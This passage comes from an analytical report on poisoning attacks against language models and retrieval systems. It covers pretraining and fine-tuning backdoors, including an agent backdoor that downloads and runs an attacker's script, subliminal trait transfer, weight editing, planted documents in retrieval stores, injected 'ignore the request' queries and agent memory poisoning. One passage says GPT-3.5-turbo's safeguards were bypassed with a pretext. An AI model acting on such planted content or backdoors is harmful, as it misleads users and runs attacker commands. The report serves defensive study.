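The number of poisoned samples affects whether a trigger works, but it may not matter for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also uses gibberish and language switching as poison, but its scaling laws describe a general loss of quality on clean text, so they do not test the finding about triggers.

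All these experiments also start with the poison already in the training set. They do not test whether an outsider could put it there. Anthropic regards this as the attacker's main difficulty, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, and resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoned text at rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Putting many of them in one batch was less efficient, perhaps because the model needs several adjustments to learn the behaviour and each batch produces only one.

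In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three trigger words followed. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a language-switching backdoor with an attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, had a larger effect than dataset size. As the rate fell across the tested range, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

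Benchmarks did not reveal these backdoors. The poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests. On ARC-Easy, a science test, the original Llama model answered 95% of the questions correctly, a version fine-tuned on clean data answered 50%, and a poisoned version answered 75%. A company that compared the poisoned model with the original would notice the drop, but it would not be evidence of poisoning, because the same fine-tuning on clean data lowered the score even more.

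### What further clean training removes

Once the German backdoor in Pythia worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. How slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three runs were too few to show a pattern. At first the model also sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this. A developer who tests a model late in training would therefore be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

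In the Llama experiments, poison placed only at the start of fine-tuning lost nearly all its effect after 100,000 clean examples. Examples that contradicted the poisoned behaviour weakened it much faster. When the team trained a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer German questions in English, 50 to 100 examples cut the attack's success rate considerably, and 100 or more brought it below 30%. Similar training brought Pythia's rate close to zero.

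These results are encouraging for a developer whose training happens to target the behaviour that the backdoor triggers. Safety training does this for harmful requests, because it teaches the model to refuse them. But developers have no obvious reason to include examples that contradict a backdoor they don't know about, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training.

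### Harmful commands and biased preferences

Making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, likewise cautions that the study does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

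Poisoning can do more harm when the target is an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned up to 0.1% of that text. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, first by fine-tuning them on example tasks and conversations, then by training them on preferred responses, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If the backdoor works, the agent downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

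The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note that files at a certain location now require the command. One of the two triggers they compared was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company.

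The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. This is generous to the attacker, since a 7% chance per attempt gives about a 90% chance over 32. It is still a reasonable measure for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly. With the prose documents at the 0.1% rate, the results after all clean training were:

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-punctuation trigger |
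|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The imitation conversations did much worse, with 3.2% and 0% for the two triggers in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. Ordinary prose is also harder to recognise as poison when filtering the data.

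Immediately after pre-training, the backdoor barely worked because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It began working once clean fine-tuning taught them that format. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor at either stage. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

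The experiment does not show that 250 poisoned documents are enough to produce harmful commands. In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In a single run with the punctuation trigger, reducing the number to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. The team did not test smaller amounts with the more effective file-path trigger. Their agents were also weak, matching the reference command exactly on only about 12% of ordinary test tasks.

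A poisoned preference was much less durable in another experiment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% poison, the largest model gave a higher probability to sentences favouring the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction tuning of both models, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, but the two largest kept less than 15%.

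Larger models retained more of the poisoned behavior after clean training in one experiment and less in the other. The trigger may account for the difference. Clean training rarely includes the condition that activates a backdoor, whereas a general preference can affect the answer to any similar question and is easier to disrupt. But the two teams also used different training methods and measures, and nobody has isolated the cause. Both teams used models smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study, which is itself much smaller than frontier models.

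### Medical misinformation

Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger, by teaching a model false claims about ordinary subjects. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to repeat medical errors.

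According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the team generated 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for realistic papers that contradicted accepted medicine, and got past its safeguards by saying that the work would help to combat misinformation. In one set of experiments, they trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on about 31 billion tokens, with false articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the text. In a passage about vaccines that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes, the researchers report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

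To measure harm, the researchers had the models complete openings such as "Risks for" followed by a medical term, and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The same models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Several features of those benchmarks help explain why:

- Most of them offer a fixed set of answers. The medical exam questions are multiple choice, and PubMedQA accepts only "yes", "no" or "maybe". A model can rank the right option highest and still write something false when it composes its own text.
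- The poison covered a limited number of medical terms, while the tests range over the whole of medicine. Most questions therefore have nothing to do with the false articles.
- Small changes disappear in the noise. MedQA has 1,273 questions in its English test set. If a model answers a quarter of them correctly, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way, or 30 questions. For the 272 questions on clinical knowledge in another benchmark, it is about five points.

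A test limited to the poisoned subjects would be more likely to find the damage, but the developer would have to know which subjects those were. The problem also occurs in large models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples scored close to clean versions on MedQA and two similar tests.

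### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

A reviewer with enough time could recognise the false medical articles by reading them, but in subliminal learning the training data contains nothing a reader could object to. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026 under a new title.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a test for subliminal learning. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences, and remove any output that refers to owls, even subtly. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining output, starting from the same model as the teacher. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that was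 not given the instruction. If the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than the control does, the preference has passed through the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when the two models start from the same weights. If the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change *d*, the models' outputs on any input differ by approximately *Jd*, where *J* is the matrix of how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to match the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of that movement with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about, and usually moves towards it. The argument assumes that the teacher's weights have changed,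 so it explains less about a teacher that has only received an instruction.

Subliminal learning does not occur in every model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, subliminal learning is a narrower problem than it first seemed, but still a practical one for developers who use LoRA to reduce training costs.

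Other follow-ups from 2026 found the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to the student in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, though the strength varied. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had the teacher paraphrase ordinary text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, sometimes even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.

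Checking for one suspected trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference could also affect how often its student model chose other colours. The affected colours formed clusters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) claims that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. Its experiments use small open models and mostly harmless traits, such as a liking for owls or a 19th-century persona, so it is too early to say how much this matters for other models and traits.

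Content filters can miss the trait because each example may look harmless by itself. A filter could catch the word "owl", but it would find nothing to flag in the sequence 845, 778, 982. A record of which model generated the data would be more useful, especially if that model shares its origins with the student model. A developer can also pass on the trait by accident, without any poisoning, by generating training data with a model that has an unnoticed flaw.

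### Changing the weights directly

An attacker can tamper with a model's weights without poisoned documents or a long training run. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

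A simplified calculation shows why an edit can be so selective. Suppose that part of a model multiplies an input vector *k*, which represents a certain drug, by a matrix *W*, and that the result determines what the model states about the drug. The attacker wants the result to be *v* instead, and replaces *W* with

*W′* = *W* + (*v* – *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*. For an input at right angles to *k*, the added term is zero, so the edit doesn't change the output. Real inputs overlap with *k*, so an edit can affect related facts, but a benchmark on other subjects may show no change.

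Data poisoning gives an attacker less control than editing a model's weights. An attacker who plants a document on the web does not know when a developer will collect it, what other text will surround it or how much later training will weaken its effect. With direct access to the weights, the attacker can test the finished model and adjust it before release. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, whose makers edited the weights of the open model GPT-J and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

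The two attacks also leave different evidence. Poisoned documents may remain in the training set, where an investigator can look for them, but the developer will sign the poisoned model as genuine because it trained the model itself. Editing a model's weights leaves no trace in the training data, but the model file no longer matches a hash or signature made before the edit.

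## Experiments on poisoned document stores and agent memory

An attacker who cannot access a model's training data or weights may still be able to plant a document in the store from which the model retrieves information. Researchers test this attack, called retrieval poisoning, on copies of public question-answering collections. They know the correct answers, so they can count how often a planted document changes the model's answer.

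### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that a planted document must meet. The index must return the document for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition), and the document must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a customer's query about refunds had the embedding (1, 0), and the company's real refund policy, at (0.8, 0.6), scored 0.8. Suppose an attacker plants a false policy with the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Its length is √(0.9216 + 0.0784) = 1, so it scores 0.96 and outranks the real policy. If the application passes only the top document to the model, the model never receives the real policy. If it passes the top five, the model receives both policies, and its answer could follow either one.

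The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeated the customer's question would score 1 but contain no false answer, while a persuasive false policy might score lower than the real one. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts. They write a passage that would lead a model to the false answer if it read nothing else, then add text in front of it to raise the similarity to the question. They use the question itself as the added text if they know nothing about the encoder. With the encoder's parameters, they can search for words that raise the score further.

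To see how the added text helps, suppose the false policy alone has the embedding (0.84, 0.54), about 33 degrees from the query, and scores 0.84. If adding the question moves the combined embedding halfway towards the query, the angle falls to about 16 degrees and the score rises to 0.96. Real encoders do not average the two parts so neatly, but adding the question still moves the embedding towards the query.

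### Five planted texts per question

PoisonedRAG used three public collections. Natural Questions (about 2.7 million documents) has short factual questions answered from Wikipedia, HotpotQA (about 5.2 million) has questions that require facts from several articles, and MS MARCO (about 8.8 million) consists of passages from web pages. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, while five earlier methods succeeded on fewer than 70%. Zou and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version with the same main figures at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

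The attacker in these tests could not read the collection or query the language model. For the 97% result, the attacker also had no access to the encoder. But the attacker knew each target question in advance and could add documents to the collection.

The attack is less surprising than its share of the collection, five texts among 2.7 million (0.0002%), suggests, because the index passes only a few documents to the model and the attacker's share of those few matters more. In a later test of the same method, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PIDP-Attack*) planted five texts per question and had the index return five. On average, 4.8 of the five were planted texts for Natural Questions, and 4.4 for MS MARCO, so the model rarely had evidence from other texts to compare with the false claim. Korn (2026, *Architecture Matters*) objects that such a test measures whether a model follows a context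 the attacker controls, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence.

Retrieving more clean documents alongside the poisoned ones reduces the attack's success rate but does not necessarily stop it. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) planted five texts per question and retrieved 50, so at least 45 of them were clean. With no defence, the attack succeeded on 67% of questions from Natural Questions, 87% from HotpotQA and 64% from MS MARCO. GPT-3.5-turbo generated the answers, and this old model may have been easier to mislead than current ones.

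### One planted document per question

An attacker who plants only one document usually has to compete with legitimate ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which tries to discredit those documents. The planted document mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information. According to Korn, two versions of the attack succeeded 95% and 97% of the time in the original tests on Natural Questions. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuthChain, which instead supports the false answer with an invented chain of evidence and appeals to authority.

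*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined these ideas into a short false history. In one example, the question is who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, but the attacker wants the answer to be Hugh Grant, who appeared in the same film. The planted document says that older cast lists name Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected the record and that several film archives now agree. A language model drafts this document, then answers the question with only the draft as context. If it does not give the false answer, it revises the draft, up to twice.

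Lu and colleagues tested 100 questions from each collection on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They planted one document per question in a shared index that held only a small part of each collection. The planted share below is calculated from their counts.

| Collection | Honest passages in the index | Planted share of the index | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | about 45% | 86–91% |
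| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 1% | 61–63% |

The Natural Questions result is a poor guide to a real document store because almost half the documents in its index were false. MS MARCO is a better test. Its index returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61–63% of all questions. Retrieval was the main obstacle, since the attack nearly always succeeded once a planted document reached the model.

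In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the size of the HotpotQA index from 1,000 to 100,000 unpoisoned passages. ToxicRAG's success rate changed less than CorruptRAG's, but the researchers tested each size only once.

ToxicRAG matched or beat four other attacks for every model and collection, by margins of 0 to 11 percentage points. These margins are too small to rank the attacks reliably, because ToxicRAG's own success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88% in a second run with the same model, encoder and number of retrieved documents. The two runs may have used different questions, since the software did not fix which ones were chosen. The newer attacks differ more clearly from PoisonedRAG. When limited to one document, PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 30–46% of the questions from Natural Questions, compared with 73–77% for the better of the two CorruptRAG versions. Explaining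 why the genuine documents are supposedly wrong therefore seems to help when the attacker cannot insert enough documents to outnumber them.

### Attacks on questions the attacker does not know

The attacks above require the attacker to predict a question. Wang and colleagues' PIDP attack works on any question, but the attacker must also be able to change the user's query on its way to the system. They might do this through a compromised browser plugin or a server that forwards requests.

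The attacker chooses an unrelated question and plants passages that answer it falsely. When a user asks something, the attacker appends an instruction to ignore the request and answer the chosen question instead. The added text also moves the query's embedding towards the planted passages, so the index is more likely to return them.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models with five planted passages and five retrieved ones. The false answer appeared in 96–100% of replies for Natural Questions, 97–100% for HotpotQA and 89–99% for MS MARCO. With only two planted passages, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the first two collections. On MS MARCO, a single planted passage succeeded about 30% of the time. Retrieving more passages sometimes weakened the attack. For one model on MS MARCO, the success rate fell from 97% with five retrieved passages to 82% with ten.

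This attack is less useful than its success rates suggest. A customer who asks about refunds and receives the name of a film director will probably notice that something is wrong. Each collection also had only one fixed target question and false answer, so the high rates may partly depend on those choices. An attacker who can rewrite queries in transit may also be able to rewrite the replies without planting anything, so PIDP is more relevant to systems in which an outsider can alter requests but not responses.

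### Poisoning a knowledge graph

Some retrieval systems convert documents into a knowledge graph before they answer questions. A language model extracts statements that connect two things, such as "Greg Wise – played – Willoughby", and the system joins these statements into a network. It then groups closely connected items into communities and summarises each community. A local search looks for individual items and connections that resemble the query, while a global search compares the query with the community summaries.

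This process disrupts the two-part document. A question at the start of a text makes no complete statement, so the system may extract nothing from it. The false claim may end up in a small, isolated group that ranks low in a search. The system also tends to drop instructions such as "ignore previous instructions", because they describe no relation between things.

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on these systems. The attacker starts with the correct answer, which can be obtained by querying the system, and invents a series of dated events that lead from it to the false one, along with an earlier background for the correct fact. Because the story includes real people and facts already in the graph, the system connects the false statements to the legitimate community. The false answer comes last in time, so the model is likely to treat it as current. An attacker with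 several targets can add invented links between the stories to form a larger false community.

The table gives average success rates over three sets of questions, which cover fiction, medicine and facts from several articles. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the false answer.

| System and search | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo, single target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary document retrieval | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
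| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 61.7% |

The graph reduced the success of every attack, especially in global search, where one planted story has little effect on the summary of a large community. But Chen and colleagues overstate this when they call the older attacks ineffective against such systems, since CorruptRAG still succeeded more than half the time in local search. The invented history accounted for much of KEPo's advantage. Without it, success on fiction questions in LightRAG's local search fell from 63.3% to 36.6%. Linking several targets added only one or two points to the averages.

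CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and KEPo all present the false answer as an update. This can work because developers add retrieval partly to give a model newer information than it learned in training. A model that rejected every document announcing a change would also miss real changes, such as a new refund limit. The planted document also explains why other sources disagree, so genuine documents that give the old answer seem to support its account.

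### How system design changes the result

Korn's comparison of four retrieval designs is the most informative of these experiments for someone building a system, because only one document per question was false and the index contained all 2.68 million passages from Natural Questions. Korn used 921 questions for which ordinary retrieval returned honest evidence among the first ten passages. GPT-5-mini was the language model in every design:

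- Plain retrieval gives the model the ten passages that best match the question, and the model answers once.
- Agentic retrieval lets the model search repeatedly, change its search terms and decide when it has enough evidence.
- In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then discuss their answers over several rounds. Another copy writes the final answer.
- A recursive language model receives every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600, and writes small programs to search and compare them.

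Korn tested each design with no planted document, with an ordinary passage that gave a false answer, and with a version of CorruptRAG that also described the correct answer as outdated. For each question, both planted documents gave the same false answer. The table's two attack-success columns cover only questions that the design answered correctly without a planted document and for which the planted document reached the design. The last column covers all 921 questions.

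| Design | Correct with no planted document | Success of the ordinary false passage | Success of CorruptRAG | Wrong answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 73% |
| Agentic retrieval | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 29% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 2% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 29% |

Korn emphasises the range of success rates, from 81.9% to 24.4%, but the last column complicates that comparison. Korn put replies that gave both answers without choosing in a separate category, and the counts imply that the success rate includes many of them. Agentic retrieval and the recursive model settled on a wrong answer almost equally often, 270 and 269 times. Their success rates differ mainly because the agentic system more often reported both answers, which at least gives the user a reason to check.

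The debate design settled on a wrong answer only 14 times in 921, but it often failed to settle on any answer. Even with no planted document, 41.4% of its replies were non-committal or gave no answer. Korn's version used a different model from the original debate system and a different way for the copies to exchange views, so the original may perform better.

#### Why some designs resisted

Korn's comparison of the two false documents closely follows the retrieval and generation conditions. CorruptRAG places the question at the start of its text, so the index returned it almost every time, while it returned the other document, an ordinary passage, for about 61.5% of questions. To isolate the effect of wording, Korn compared success rates on the questions where both documents reached the model. The difference on those questions reflects wording, and the rest of CorruptRAG's advantage came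 from more frequent retrieval.

For plain retrieval, CorruptRAG's advantage over the ordinary passage was 50.2 percentage points, of which wording accounted for 32.2 and retrieval for 18.0. For agentic retrieval, wording accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points. Better filtering of search results would therefore leave much of the problem in place, because a persuasive document that got through would still mislead the model. In the debate design, the claim that other sources were outdated gave the attack no measurable benefit. Each copy of the model in that design read its passage separately, and the final writer received the copies' arguments instead of the original text.

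The agentic system probably resisted the ordinary passage because further searches found more evidence from unpoisoned documents. Korn argues that these searches also exposed it to more of CorruptRAG's misleading language, since 63% of the agentic system's wrong answers repeated phrases such as "outdated", against 34% for plain retrieval. The figures do not show this, because the agentic system gave far fewer wrong answers. It repeated the phrases in about 170 of them, compared with about 227 for plain retrieval. Its remaining errors may be the cases in which the false explanation was most convincing.

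The recursive model's programs may have compared the evidence more carefully, or the planted document may have mattered less as one of 2,600 passages than as one of ten. Korn's experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because only the recursive model received the larger collection. With the extra reading, its median response took 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for agentic retrieval and 6.4 for plain retrieval.

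Korn used the ordinary false passage to imitate an outdated or mistaken entry. With plain retrieval, the model gave the passage's false answer in about half the cases where the passage reached it, although accurate evidence was available. A forgotten price list could therefore cause similar errors without an attacker, though it is less likely to address the question as directly as Korn's passages did.

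### Poisoning an agent's memory

Some agents keep a long-term memory, which may contain notes about the user or records of earlier tasks used as examples. Munir and colleagues report that researchers have extended retrieval poisoning to several targets, including agent memory. Here too, the planted material must reach the model and change what it does. If an agent loads all its notes at the start of each session, a planted note always reaches the model. If it searches its memory by similarity, a planted record must resemble a later request to be retrieved.

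AgentPoison, an attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues described in 2024, exploits searchable agent memories. The attacker adds a few records that demonstrate a harmful action, then looks for a short trigger that moves the embedding of any request containing it towards those records. In two dimensions, ordinary requests might lie near (1, 0), while requests with the trigger lie near (0, 1), beside the attacker's records. Without the trigger, the agent retrieves legitimate records and behaves normally. The effect resembles a backdoor, but the model's weights are unchanged and deleting the records removes it. The attacker needs write access to the memory and a way to get the trigger into a request.

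MINJA, a memory injection attack from 2025, plants misleading records in an agent's memory without direct write access. The attacker uses the agent like any other user but words the requests so that the agent itself saves the record. In a hospital system, for example, the record might show the agent looking up one patient's data under another patient's number. When a different user later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve this record as an example and repeat the mistake. The attack only works if users share the agent's memory. Permissions do not prevent it, because the agent's own account is allowed to write to that memory.

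Memory poisoning is more dangerous than a malicious instruction the model reads once, because the agent can load the saved instruction in many later sessions. Suppose a model follows a malicious instruction 5% of the time. If the model reads it in an email during a single session, the attacker has a 5% chance of success. If the agent saves the instruction and loads it in 100 later sessions, the chance that the model follows it at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This assumes that the sessions are independent. The real figure could be much lower, because a model that reliably recognises the instruction would refuse it every time.

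Persistence also makes an attack harder to trace and clean up. Deleting the original email does not delete a note that the agent derived from it, and the note may not include its source. Accurate information to check the note against may also be scarce. A company's document store may contain several copies of its refund policy, but an assistant may have only one note about which supplier the user prefers. The model then has no other records to compare with the note to find the error, whereas the agentic system in Korn's experiment could make such a comparison.

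### How closely the experiments match real systems

As in the experiments on training data, the researchers inserted the false documents themselves, so the results do not show how often an attacker could insert them. How hard that would be depends on the store. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. A company's internal index is less exposed, but it may accept suppliers' emails, customers' tickets or files from any employee.

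Knowing the question is a smaller obstacle because many questions are easy to predict, such as how long customers have to return goods. The attacker also does not need the exact wording. Munir and colleagues found that planted texts containing a reworded question ranked nearly the same as texts that repeated it exactly.

The benchmark questions may make the attacks look either too strong or too weak. Korn found that questions with short answers, typically about 15 characters, tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while questions with longer, multi-part answers were more resistant. Employees often ask about procedures, which need longer answers. But a model may have learned the answers to Wikipedia questions in training and use that knowledge to reject a false claim, whereas it has no such knowledge of a company's private refund limit.

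Small samples and automated scoring add uncertainty. With 100 questions, a measured success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Lu and colleagues used the same DeepSeek model to write the planted documents and to judge whether they had worked. Wang and colleagues searched each reply for the exact false answer, which would count an attack as successful even if the reply mentioned that answer only to reject it. Korn checked an automated judge against human labels for 384 replies and found 86.5% agreement. But only about half of the replies that the judge classed as giving the correct answer and pointing out the contradiction belonged in that category.

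It is also unclear how much a better model would help. Korn cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Claude resisted planted documents much better than others. But when Chen and colleagues used Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 to answer fiction questions in LightRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded 63–64% of the time with each. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026.

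## Experiments on vector drift and altered embeddings

The planted documents in the previous experiments misled a model while the index worked as designed. In vector drift, every document may be genuine, but the index returns the wrong ones because the stored embeddings no longer match the queries. Four kinds of change can cause this:

- Engineers replace the encoder and leave the old embeddings in the index.
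- The documents change, or users start asking about them in new words, while the encoder stays the same.
- Engineers change how the pipeline splits documents, or how the index stores and searches vectors.
- Someone with write access deliberately alters the stored embeddings.

Researchers have measured encoder changes in the most detail. There is much less evidence on the other causes, and hardly any on splitting.

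### A changed encoder

Two encoders can represent meaning equally well and still use different coordinates, just as two maps of the same town can have north at the top or at the side. Suppose a company's new encoder maps the refund policy from the earlier example to (0.8, 0.6) and an irrelevant canteen menu to (0, –1). The old encoder placed every text 90 degrees anticlockwise from its new position, and the index still holds those old embeddings. A customer asks about refunds, and the new encoder maps the query to (1, 0).

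| Document | New encoder's embedding | Embedding in the index | Score if the encoders matched | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | (0.8, 0.6) | (–0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | –0.6 |
| Canteen menu | (0, –1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The menu now ranks first with a perfect score. The similarity between the two documents is –0.6 in either set of coordinates, and a rotation also preserves the distance between every other pair of stored vectors. A check that only compares stored embeddings with one another therefore doesn't detect the change, and the database raises no error.

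Real encoders differ by more than a rotation. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) used queries from a new encoder to search databases of one million items indexed with an old one. A result counted as correct if it was among the ten nearest neighbours the new encoder would have found had it encoded every item. The table shows how much of the new encoder's Recall@10 remained with no correction and with two kinds of learned mapping that convert each new query into the old coordinates.

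| Data and upgrade | No mapping | Rotation | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, MiniLM to MPNet | 65.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| DBpedia, MiniLM to MPNet | 58.9% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Emotion, MiniLM to MPNet | 72.3% | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| LAION images, small to large CLIP | 63.5% | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| AG-News, GloVe to MPNet | 21.3% | 58.7% | 71.5% |

GloVe is a much older and simpler method that averages fixed word vectors. Even the best mapping recovered less than three quarters of the recall.

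The rotation comes from a standard technique called orthogonal Procrustes. Engineers encode a sample of documents with both encoders. The columns of a matrix *A* hold the old embeddings, and the columns of *B* hold the new embeddings of the same documents. The technique finds the matrix *R* that minimises

‖*A* – *RB*‖², subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*

The first expression adds up the squared differences between the old embeddings and the converted new ones. The condition limits *R* to rotations and reflections, which leave lengths and angles unchanged. A program solves the problem by computing the singular value decomposition *AB*ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and setting *R* = *UV*ᵀ. In the example above, the two documents are enough to recover the 90-degree turn. The mapping converts the query (1, 0) into (0, 1), which correctly scores 0.8 against the stored refund policy and 0 against the menu.

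Vejendla trained each mapping on 20,000 documents, or 2% of the database, and the mapping added less than 10 microseconds to a query. On AG-News, 5,000 documents were enough to recover more than 97% of the recall. The remaining errors often involved rare names or articles on the border between two topics. A single mapping for the whole database also worked poorly when the embeddings of different kinds of document had shifted in different ways. In a synthetic test of this problem, a single mapping recovered 85% of the recall, while two specialised ones averaged 94%.

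Some of the paper's other figures are hard to accept as they stand. MiniLM's embeddings have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768, and Vejendla does not explain how the test compared them without a mapping. Separately trained encoders have no obvious reason to share coordinates, so one would expect recall close to zero, not 59–72%. The 21% for GloVe is even more puzzling, because the test passed the GloVe vectors through a random projection, which should have removed any resemblance between the coordinates. The estimates of computing time also conflict. Re-encoding a million items takes about 100 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) in one comparison and 30 to 60 minutes in another. By the second estimate, training a mapping takes perhaps 15 to 60 times less computing time than re-encoding, not over 100 times less as the paper claims.

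### Whether a mapping beats the old encoder

A company that isn't ready to rebuild its index can also avoid drift by keeping the old encoder for both documents and queries. Vejendla does not report how well this works. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, made this comparison for 16 pairs of encoders on a million web passages and a collection of program code. They counted a result as correct if assessors had judged it relevant to the query.

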